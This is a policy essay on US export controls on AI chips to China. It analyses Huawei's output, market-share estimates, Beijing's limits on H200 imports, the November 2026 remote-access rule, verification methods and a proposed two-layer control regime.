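CNAS's estimate that China would make 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026 is the average of two very different forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, assuming that memory would limit production and that Huawei would use all the HBM China could get. Bloomberg expected Huawei to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS converted both forecasts to H200-equivalents by TPP, assuming that a 910D would match an H100.

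CNAS's average implies that a 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H200. SemiAnalysis' forecast therefore comes to about 230,000 H200-equivalents and Bloomberg's to about 550,000.

Newer figures suggest supply was higher than CNAS expected. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC, cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). If all of them were 910Cs, Huawei alone supplied about 430,000 H200-equivalents in six months, more than CNAS expected from the whole country in a year.

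However, the shipments may have included weaker models and chips that Huawei already had in stock. Some could contain the silicon that Huawei probably obtained from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company through Sophgo. CNAS's figure may therefore still be about right for new production, though it now looks low for total supply.

Both figures are small compared with American purchases. CNAS estimates that OpenAI had a little over 900,000 H200-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its figure for a year of Chinese production is about two-fifths of one American company's stock. The gap could narrow as Huawei's designs improve. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, so the same number of chips would supply more compute.

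### Why the market shares disagree

Estimates of Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market range from about half to around 90%, with IDC's among the lowest. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the Chinese share above half.

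Forecasts for the whole year are higher. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21%. The brokerage Bernstein expects a steeper fall for Nvidia, from about 40% to about 8%, according to ABC News.

| Estimate | Period | Foreign share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
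| IDC, chips shipped | First half of 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28%, T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4%, Hygon 3% |
| Li | July 2026 | – | Over 50% |
| TrendForce, AI servers | Forecast for 2026 | 21% | Chip suppliers 56%, internet companies' own designs 23% |
| Bernstein, AI chips | Forecast for 2026 | Nvidia about 8% | Huawei about 50% |

The figures cover different suppliers and periods. IDC's five named Chinese suppliers add up to 47%, or 81% with Nvidia. The other 19% belongs to AMD and smaller suppliers, several of them Chinese, so the Chinese share in IDC's count could be anywhere from 47% to 66%. Bernstein's forecast leaves 92% for everyone except Nvidia, so the Chinese share would be around 90% only if AMD and other foreign companies sell very little. Bernstein and TrendForce were also forecasting a full year, whereas IDC counted the first six months.

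Counting chips ignores differences in their computing power. If all of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were H20s and all of Huawei's were 910Cs, Huawei supplied more than four times as much computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia's were all H200s instead, Nvidia supplied about 1.6 times as much as Huawei. The first case is probably closer to the truth. According to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), Kessler said in mid-July that H200 deliveries had begun, but in very limited numbers.

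A high share also doesn't mean the local chips are good enough for every job. Li reports that Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models in China. Tang and Tran explain that the H200 has more mature software than Huawei's chips, better networking in large clusters, and more performance per watt, although the gap narrows when engineers tune their systems closely to the Chinese hardware.

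The rival's total compute from all sources is the useful figure for judging whether export controls preserve a frontier lead. Its chipmakers' market share can rise while that total falls, as in the first year of the hypothetical ban.

### Beijing's limits on the H200

The January 2026 rule let American companies apply to sell the H200 to China, but Beijing then decided how many could enter. CNAS reports that customs officials told agents the chips were not permitted, while other authorities told companies not to buy them "unless necessary" and discussed exemptions for research and universities. Beijing issued no formal ban. CNAS compares this with China's 2021 limits on fertiliser exports, which officials also enforced through customs inspections so they could adjust the flow at will.

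Tang and Tran describe reports of another condition, under which companies could import foreign chips only if they also bought Chinese ones in a ratio of 70 to 30. If the 70 refers to Chinese chips, companies would have to buy 70 of them for every 30 they imported. American exports under such a rule would help Chinese chipmakers find customers.

Beijing relaxed its position in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could request H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China still aimed for self-sufficiency.

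By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Chinese companies can still train models on chips in foreign data centres, so Beijing's limit protected Chinese chipmakers' home market without necessarily denying Chinese developers the compute.

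By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but she didn't give a reason or say whether the halt would be permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) also reports.

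The published figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the $27,000 reportedly offered for an H200, that revenue equals about 89,000 chips, far fewer than the stock in Hong Kong. Washington had approved the sale of 272,000 AI chips as of May, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). Presumably it approved more later, and Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of the chips in Hong Kong.

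Even so, Beijing clearly kept out a lot of computing power. The Hong Kong stock is about one and a half times CNAS's estimate of China's production for the year. If Chinese developers own a million H200-equivalents and American developers own ten million, giving Chinese developers another 600,000 would cut the American lead from ten to one to about six to one. At fiftyfold annual growth in effective compute, that would shorten the lead by about six weeks.

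### Whether the controls caused the growth

China's chipmakers have grown since the controls began, but they might have grown anyway. Beijing was funding them by 2014, long before the first AI chip controls. However, ABC News describes a rush towards self-sufficiency after 2019, when the United States began to cut Huawei off from advanced chips.

Ordinary memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix make in China, offers a rough comparison. CXMT has had to compete with them for customers at home, yet it has become the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, with 10% of global revenue. In HBM, where the controls removed much of the legal foreign supply, CXMT has only just reached limited production. This suggests that Chinese chipmakers can grow without a ban on competing imports, and that such a ban doesn't quickly produce a good substitute.

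This is weak evidence of how large the effect is, because HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory, CXMT started on it later, and US limits on equipment may have held back both products.

The events of 2026 offer another partial test of whether US controls were the main reason that Chinese companies bought local chips. If they were, relaxing them should have slowed the change. Yet TrendForce expected the combined share of Chinese suppliers and internet companies' own designs to rise from 66% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Beijing's policy explains much of that rise. But Chinese buyers had also seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again within months, so they had a reason to keep a local supplier whatever the current rule was. The controls could therefore have kept encouraging substitution after Washington relaxed them.

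A better estimate would compare Chinese companies that lost access to American technology with similar companies that didn't, before and after the controls. A fair comparison is hard to find. BIS often restricts companies because they are advancing quickly, so their research might have outpaced other companies' even without the controls. If Beijing gives the restricted companies extra money, the comparison measures the effect of the subsidy along with that of the control. Unrestricted companies may also change their behavior because they fear being restricted next.

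For a designer of export controls, the number of working chips a rival makes per year, converted to H200-equivalents, would be a better outcome to measure than patents. A company can patent a chip that nobody can manufacture at a useful yield, so patents could rise without any increase in the rival's compute.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study of American suppliers gives some support to the first step of the mechanism. Those suppliers dropped Chinese customers they weren't required to drop, and the customers presumably had to buy elsewhere, which would have given Chinese suppliers an opening. This evidence doesn't establish how much faster Chinese chipmakers grew as a result, which determines whether the hypothetical ban backfires in the sixth year, the ninth or never.

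The most plausible reading of this evidence is that Beijing would have built a chip industry anyway, and that the controls brought that industry customers and made building it more urgent.

### The argument for keeping China dependent

ITIF and Nvidia conclude that selling China chips slightly below the frontier would slow Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers, and that the revenue would help fund American research. ITIF concedes that China won't depend on American chips forever, so it claims only that these sales would delay China's independence.

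Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. He has an obvious interest in the argument, but even if his figure is somewhat high, the fall to IDC's 34% is large.

CNAS and others reply that sales add to China's compute without slowing its move to local chips. Tang and Tran expected China to use imported H200s as a temporary bridge while its own capacity grew. They also argue that conditions on sales can defeat the purpose of selling, which is to keep China dependent on American chips. Stricter monitoring makes a sale more acceptable to security officials in Washington, but it also gives Beijing more reason to worry about spying and to prefer its own chips.

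Renewed sales did not take business from Chinese chipmakers on any visible scale in 2026, although ITIF's position implied that they would. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of the year, and Chinese makers could raise prices because demand exceeded supply. When local makers are already selling everything they can produce, an imported H200 goes to a buyer they couldn't have served.

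The shortage of memory therefore weakens the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips, at least for now. If CXMT solves its yield problem and Chinese chips become plentiful, American chips would compete with them for the same customers, and ITIF's argument would be stronger. But Beijing would then need American chips less and have more reason to keep them out.

The claim about research funding was also weak in 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it reported for that quarter. Its total revenue had doubled in a year while its position in China shrank.

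CNAS's prediction was more accurate, although only half of it was tested in 2026. Substitution continued, as CNAS expected, but the sales added little compute inside China because Beijing admitted so few chips. It is therefore unclear how much a large supply of H200s would have helped Chinese developers. CNAS reports that Chinese AI companies themselves call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck, which suggests the chips would have helped considerably.

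Supporters of sales can fairly answer that Washington allowed the H200 too late, after Beijing had already turned to promoting local chips. Unbroken sales from 2022 might have kept Chinese companies on Nvidia's hardware for longer, and nothing that happened in 2026 rules this out. But this is a weak argument for designing controls around sales from late 2026 onward, because those sales need Beijing's permission, which it has mostly refused.

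### What home-made chips mean for each goal

A government that wants to preserve a lead can tolerate a rival chip industry as long as it subtracts that industry's output from the imports it allows. Suppose American companies add 10 million H200-equivalents a year and Washington wants them to add ten times as much as China does. China can then add 1 million, so if its own factories make 390,000, it can import up to 610,000. BIS instead tied the cap in its January rule to American purchases of each product and made no allowance for Chinese production.

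Once Chinese factories make a million chips a year, even a complete ban on chip exports to China can't restore the ratio if the factories' output keeps growing faster than American purchases. The United States would have to build more compute or slow the factories, for example through the limits on memory and equipment that cost allied companies sales.

ITIF's argument leads to nearly the opposite advice. If imports slow Chinese chipmakers, Washington should sell more as Chinese output grows, because US chips can then take sales from local ones. Anyone designing export controls has to decide which effect is larger, and the evidence from 2026 favours counting the chips.

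Denial fares much worse against a rival chip industry. At CNAS's estimate of Chinese production, China would need about six months to make enough chips to train the hypothetical dangerous model that takes 200,000 H200s. Export controls can delay a state with an industry of that size, but they can't hold it below a fixed capability for long.

Small groups don't have their own chip factories, so their access to rival chips depends on whether Chinese companies sell abroad. A group that needs 820 H200s could use about 1,100 Ascend 910Cs instead, which is 0.2% of what Huawei shipped in China in six months. In late 2026, demand inside China probably did more than any American rule to keep such chips off the world market. That protection will weaken if the memory shortage ends. Keeping the chips from an extremist group would then depend on Beijing's export policy and how carefully Chinese sellers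 check their customers.

Chinese exports would also weaken rules that sort countries into tiers. Governments in the middle tier accept American security conditions because they have few other places to buy advanced chips. If Huawei had chips to spare, it could match a country's basic allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule with about 66,000 910Cs, or roughly three weeks of its shipments in early 2026.

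CNAS warns that further American chip sales to China could help Huawei expand abroad. If Chinese companies ran their own data centres on Nvidia chips, Huawei could export more of its output, and the countries that bought it might become tied to Chinese technology. The sales could therefore reduce Washington's influence in countries such as Malaysia.

Washington could compete by offering those countries better chips on easier terms. This would fit the goal of preserving a frontier lead, since few of the chips would reach China if the countries enforced limits on resale and rental. But it would make it harder to deny fixed capabilities, because the checks on who uses the chips are the easiest terms to give up.

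## Combining several instruments in one regime

The economist Jan Tinbergen showed in the 1950s that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent policy instruments. A central bank that controls only an interest rate can't choose both the inflation rate and the exchange rate, because the right setting for one will be right for the other only by luck. A government with a single per-chip threshold has the same problem, because denying fixed capabilities and preserving a frontier lead require different thresholds.

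A second instrument helps only if it works differently from the first. Let x₁ and x₂ be the settings of two instruments, and y₁ and y₂ the outcomes that the government cares about, with

y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂

y₂ = c·x₁ + d·x₂

The government can reach any pair of outcomes as long as ad and bc differ. If they are equal, both instruments move the outcomes in the same proportion, so the second only does more of what the first does. The limits on TPP and performance density are close to this case, because both withhold powerful chips regardless of the buyer. A cap on the rival's total and an identity check on every large customer are much more independent of each other.

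Denying fixed capabilities and preserving a frontier lead each require only an upper limit on someone's computing power, so a regime that withheld nearly all chips from everyone would achieve both. Tinbergen's rule, that a policy needs at least as many independent instruments as goals, becomes a constraint once the government also wants to sell chips and keep its allies. The government then needs one instrument that acts on small dangerous groups and another that acts on the rival.

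| Layer | Use for the denial goal | Use for the lead goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip threshold | Slight, since weak chips add up | Raises the rival's costs if it follows the best chips |
| Quantity cap | Good if it is low, absolute and per user | Good if it follows the leader's purchases |
| Equipment and HBM controls | Delay the day when an uncontrolled seller has chips to spare | Slow the rival's own production |
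| Foundry checks | Slight, since small groups don't design chips | Stop the rival from having chips made abroad |
| Data-centre end-use control | Good only if it covers every tenant | Limits what the rival can rent |
| Customer screening | Essential, since it looks for the dangerous user directly | Finds the rival's subsidiaries and fronts |
| Location verification | Finds missing chips, often too late | Measures and discourages leaks to the rival |

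### What the data-centre control allows

The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added a new licence requirement to US controls. It applies to chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or a D:5 country, and officials must review applications case by case.

The requirement also applies after the sale. Morrison Foerster points out that if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, whoever holds the chips at that point needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

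The threshold of 12 million equals about 758 H200s. Dividing it by 16 gives the chips' combined peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) operations a second. Training runs achieve only part of that peak, and at 40% utilisation the chips would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second.

| Training compute | Time on 758 H200s | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 39 days | – |
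| 10²⁵ operations | 386 days | Level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10.6 years | Level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. Even so, no developer could train a competitive frontier model in one data centre below the threshold. The threshold is also low by past standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for computing clusters about 130 times higher, at 10²⁰ operations a second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

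The threshold is stricter for any single data centre than preserving a lead requires, because 758 chips are trivial beside an American developer's million chips. But BIS set no limit on how many data centres a Chinese company can use, so a hundred unconnected ones could supply 75,800 H200s without a licence. Splitting a training run between them would be slow, but they could run copies of a finished model without this delay. Because the threshold is fixed, it will also shrink relative to the frontier each year, which isn't necessary for keeping a lead steady.

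The control's limit is set at about the right level for denying capabilities, but its coverage is wrong. The hypothetical model that needs 200,000 H200s today would need only 758 after 2.4 years if software efficiency improved tenfold a year, or after about five years if it improved threefold a year. A limit that holds for that long would be useful. But although BIS justifies the control partly by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, a group with a front company in Europe or Africa falls outside it.

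The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. This spares ordinary business, and BIS judges that these systems don't pose the same threat. But it also gives a company such as ByteDance a legitimate reason to rent far more than 758 chips, so somebody has to check what it does with them. Ansari cites software that identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who are trying to evade detection. Companies also train recommender systems, so telling that training apart from language model training is probably harder than detecting AI training in general.

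### Checks at the foundry

A rival can also get chips by designing its own and paying a foreign foundry to make them, as Huawei probably did through Sophgo. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies. They must presume that the advanced logic chips they handle are restricted data-centre chips unless they can establish otherwise, so a foundry needs evidence to clear an order even when it has no particular suspicion of the customer.

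In an update to the rule from April, BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption. Two require BIS to have approved the chip's designer or the packaging company, and the third requires the designer to qualify as "authorized" under the rule's criteria. The November rule leaves fewer of these routes to designers in places where AI chips need a licence. Which routes remain depends on where the designer or its parent company is located.

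These checks mainly help to preserve the lead. Stopping a single scheme on the scale of Sophgo's could matter more than years of customs inspections. The checks do much less against an extremist group, which would find it far easier to buy finished chips than to design its own. They also burden honest designers in countries such as Singapore, who may need approval before a foundry will make an advanced chip unrelated to AI.

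### What inspectors could verify within a year

All of these layers depend on knowing where the chips are, who uses them, and for what. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assessed ten methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. The effectiveness ratings below are their qualitative judgements, not test results. The last column is an assessment of which goal each method suits better.

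| Method | What it can establish | Effectiveness | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The chips are where the owner says | High | Lead, since inspectors can visit only the larger sites |
| Fixed cameras or guided video tours (two methods) | The same, at lower cost | Medium | Lead |
| Random return requests | Sampled chips are still in the country | High | Lead, or denial with large samples |
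| Timed signals | Roughly where a running chip is | High | Lead |
| Tracing shipping documents | The chips went to the declared buyer | Low | Lead |
| Customer screening, and audits of it (two methods) | Who owns and controls the buyer | Medium | Both |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | The stated purpose is plausible | Low | Denial |
| Audits of rented computing power | How much each customer received | Medium | Lead, or denial if providers share records |

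The timed signals work because data can't travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about half a percent of what Nvidia earned from licensed chip sales to China in the quarter that ended in October.

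Nvidia is developing a way to check the location of its Blackwell chips using signal timings. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported AI chips. But the timing method doesn't work on a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that a determined owner could distort the timings. Tang and Tran report that early prototypes are precise to within a few hundred miles, which could leave doubt about which side of a border a chip is on. They see the signals as a way to decide which chips to investigate first. Location checks also can't identify who is renting a chip.

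Random return requests are simpler. BIS would choose serial numbers from a register and give the owners a day or two to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace failed chips, so removing a few more would be a small burden.

The number of chips to sample depends on whether the goal is to preserve a lead or deny a capability. If a country has 100,000 H200s and 5,000 have gone missing, 60 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. If only 820 are missing, enough for the small group in earlier examples, the same chance takes about 365 requests. If better software means that the group needs only 82, it takes about 3,600. Even a successful request reveals the loss only after the group has the chips. That delay is acceptable for preserving a lead, because officials can close the route before many more chips pass through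 it, but it may be too late to deny the group the capability.

Physical inspection has limits too. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works rather than rely on its labels.

The audits of rented computing power have become more useful since the November rule. A cloud company would report each customer's total computation, which is peak speed multiplied by utilisation, time and number of chips, the same formula used for the 386 days above. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so most of the data exist. A meter built into the chip itself would be harder to falsify, but Ansari cites estimates that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another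 four years to become widespread enough.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that the compute needed for some of the worst uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, "may not be exceptionally large". If so, an actor could get enough compute at home or from smugglers. This seriously weakens denial, because the methods Avellar and Grunewald rate most highly track chips, while they give methods that examine a user's purpose a low or medium rating.

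### How one layer moves demand to another

Buyers can get computing power by owning chips or renting them. Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on renting would push some companies towards buying less advanced chips, which could increase smuggling. Allowing more chip sales would reduce demand for American cloud services, because owning hardware can be cheaper and is less exposed to changes in policy. If countries define remote access differently, customers can also move to providers outside the United States.

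The lead depends on the total number of chips Chinese companies can use through all channels. If a company loses 10,000 rented chips to a rental control and buys 6,000 to replace them, the control has reduced its total by 4,000. In Tinbergen's terms, rental and purchase controls are less independent than they look, because tightening one can increase demand through the channel the other covers.

In 2026, for example, Beijing admitted few H200s to the mainland, which gave the companies licensed to buy them a reason to use them in foreign data centres. Washington's November rule then restricted that route. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman note in *No Red Flags* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS direct authority over remote access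 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but it isn't yet law.

If demand moves to data centres in the United States, the rival still gets the compute, but American authorities are better placed to inspect the site and perhaps to cut off the customer in a crisis. They can't do either with a chip in Shanghai, so the move isn't the worst result for a government that wants to preserve a lead. It makes little difference to denying capabilities unless the American provider screens its tenants better than the foreign one did.

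Customers could also stay under a threshold by splitting work between providers. Members of Tang and Tran's working group estimated that officials might have to set the threshold ten times lower if a customer could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters. That would lower the November rule's threshold to about 76 H200s per data centre. BIS counts linked data centres together, which addresses one operator dividing its own site but not a customer renting from ten unrelated companies.

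To detect that, cloud companies would have to compare customers' payments, identities and patterns of use. Most of the customers they examined would be researchers and ordinary businesses. Some working group members replied that a threshold aimed at frontier training could stay high enough to spare nearly all of these users. They are right if the goal is to preserve a lead, but a threshold meant to deny fixed capabilities would have to fall towards the amounts of computing power that start-ups and university departments rent.

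Each new condition also gives customers a reason to leave. Tang and Tran's point that monitoring pushes Beijing towards its own chips also applies to rented computing power. They add that each condition can shorten the period in which American companies influence what China uses. A regime with six layers of conditions could therefore control less compute than one with three. The risk is greatest for conditions that provide little information, such as a second declaration of use from a customer an auditor has already checked.

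### Whether layers can work with the staff available

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will largely fail, because smugglers evade them and developers learn to do more with less hardware. It recommends combining three kinds of restriction: thresholds on training compute, limits on who may query a model and how much, and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud. Evading all three would be much harder than evading one or two.

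Combining imperfect controls makes them more effective when they are obstacles on the same route. If an actor has to pass three independent checks and each catches half of those who try, only one in eight gets through. But buying chips, renting computing power and downloading models are alternative routes, and an actor needs only one of them. Limits on queries, for example, do nothing against a group that has downloaded a model's weights and runs them on its own machines. Combining controls therefore helps preserve a lead more reliably than it denies a fixed capability, because each control reduces the rival's total computing power even if others fail, while a single open route can be enough to obtain the capability.

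Chatham House adds that the layers need common rules among allies, because gaps appear wherever each country has its own regime. The November rule relies more on threats. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Threats may work on governments that depend on American chips, but a government that resents them won't give BIS access to its company registers and inspectors.

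The obvious objection to adding instruments is that BIS can't enforce the ones it has. In February 2026 testimony, the US Department of Commerce (2026) described its own enforcement resources as "spread thin". The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* counted 247 people in export enforcement, with officers posted in nine places abroad. These staff cover every controlled product, not just AI chips.

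BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, up from $235 million in 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, 38 engineers, and 40 export control officers abroad. Mondaq describes the request as adding 1,077 positions, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives the same figure without calling the positions additional. They are probably not all additional, since the listed additions total only 425. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would leave BIS short.

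By a rough calculation, the 40 new officers could make 2,000 visits a year if each visited 50 data centres. Malaysia's projected 3.5 gigawatts of capacity would fill 70 sites of 50 megawatts each, so the officers could inspect every such site in several countries more than once a year. But if an H200 uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the same capacity could power about 2,800 clusters of 820 chips. To find one dangerous cluster among those, inspectors would need to know which tenants to suspect.

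The staff shortage is therefore a much stronger objection to a denial regime than to one that preserves a lead. It is also a reason to choose layers that people outside BIS can operate. Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, with BIS reviewing the high-risk cases, but the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting them. The auditors would need some independence from the companies that pay them.

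The first weeks of the November rule give some support to this approach. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and that banks froze loans for related projects. Companies and lenders acted before BIS could have inspected much. They may also have stopped harmless trade, since a bank that doubts its customer has no reason to wait for a licensing decision.

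Earlier layers evidently leaked on a large scale. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that is about a million chips, more than CNAS's estimate of what the January rule would allow. Part of their evidence is public trade data, in which China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it shipped them. The category includes ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest AI servers. The 1.5-gigawatt total also relies on private data, so it is less certain than the existence of the trade. If the total is even half right, smuggling far exceeds the small, irregular batches that FDD described.

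Who writes the rules may also affect how well BIS can enforce them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, on the November rule: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS officials have to interpret the 12 million TPP threshold for thousands of exporters, though they did not draft it.

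### A regime with two layers

Following Tinbergen's rule, a designer could build one layer for each goal. The numbers here are illustrative. The first layer, for high-risk users, would apply everywhere. Anyone who would own or rent more than 8 million TPP in total, about 500 H200s, would have to pass a check of identity, ownership and line of business. Users with known links to terrorism, weapons programmes or hostile armed forces could not own or rent any chips. After 2.6 years of tenfold software gains, 500 H200s could train the hypothetical dangerous model, so officials would have to lower the limit before then.

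The second layer applies to Chinese companies as a group, and its limits move with the frontier. These companies may use chips up to half as fast as the best on sale, until the compute they add in a year from all sources reaches a tenth of what American companies add. In the earlier example, Chinese production left room for 610,000 imported H200-equivalents a year. Here that allowance covers both imports and foreign rentals, so a company can't gain extra allowance by switching between them.

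A terrorist group's front company orders 820 H200s from an unsuspecting dealer in a country that BIS hasn't listed, so the November rule wouldn't stop the sale. Under the two-layer regime, an order above 500 chips triggers an audit. The auditor finds that the company has no business that would need so many, and the dealer refuses the order. The group could still place several smaller orders under different names, which sellers would detect only by sharing records. Screening makes the group's task slower and riskier, but Avellar and Grunewald rate screening only as medium because a sophisticated buyer can get past it.

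A Dutch university wants 600 H200s for climate and language research. The second layer doesn't affect it, and the November rule lets it buy freely. The first layer requires one check, which a well-known public institution should pass in days. But if officials cut the limit by two-thirds a year to match threefold gains in software, the limit will fall to about 56 H200s within two years, and many individual departments will need checks. Officials could exempt accredited universities, but they would then rely on each university to know who uses its shared machines. This burden comes entirely from the denial goal, since checking the university doesn't help preserve the American lead.

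A Malaysian cloud company wants 30,000 H200s. It will rent 10,000 to a Chinese laboratory and the rest to local banks, hospitals and start-ups. The November rule requires a licence because Malaysia is on the list, and the Chinese tenant takes the data centre far above the 758-chip threshold. Under the two-layer regime, the Chinese laboratory's 10,000 chips count towards the 610,000, and the company accepts location checks and twice-yearly audits instead of needing a licence for every order. To preserve the lead, the auditor only needs to know how much the Chinese tenant uses. For denial, the auditor must also look for small tenants who rent elsewhere under other names. This requires examining the banks' and hospitals' records too, and some of them may prefer a provider with fewer checks.

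The Chinese laboratory has 10,000 more H200s at home, which makes 20,000 in all, or about 3% of the group's allowance. Officials know who runs the laboratory's chips and know of no military links. Because the chips also don't threaten a ten-to-one lead, officials approve them under the second layer. At 40% utilisation, the 20,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. If the laboratory then publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the terrorist group can download the kind of model that the first layer kept it from training.

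Officials could make approval depend on a promise not to publish dangerous models, much as the January rule restricts the transfer of weights by companies that rent out computing power. But the laboratory could avoid the promise by training on Huawei's chips, which need no American licence. Officials could instead cut the laboratory's chip allowance far enough to prevent the training, but that would hold a rival state's developers to the limit meant for terrorists. It would also bring the lost sales and encouragement to Chinese chipmakers that the second layer was supposed to avoid.
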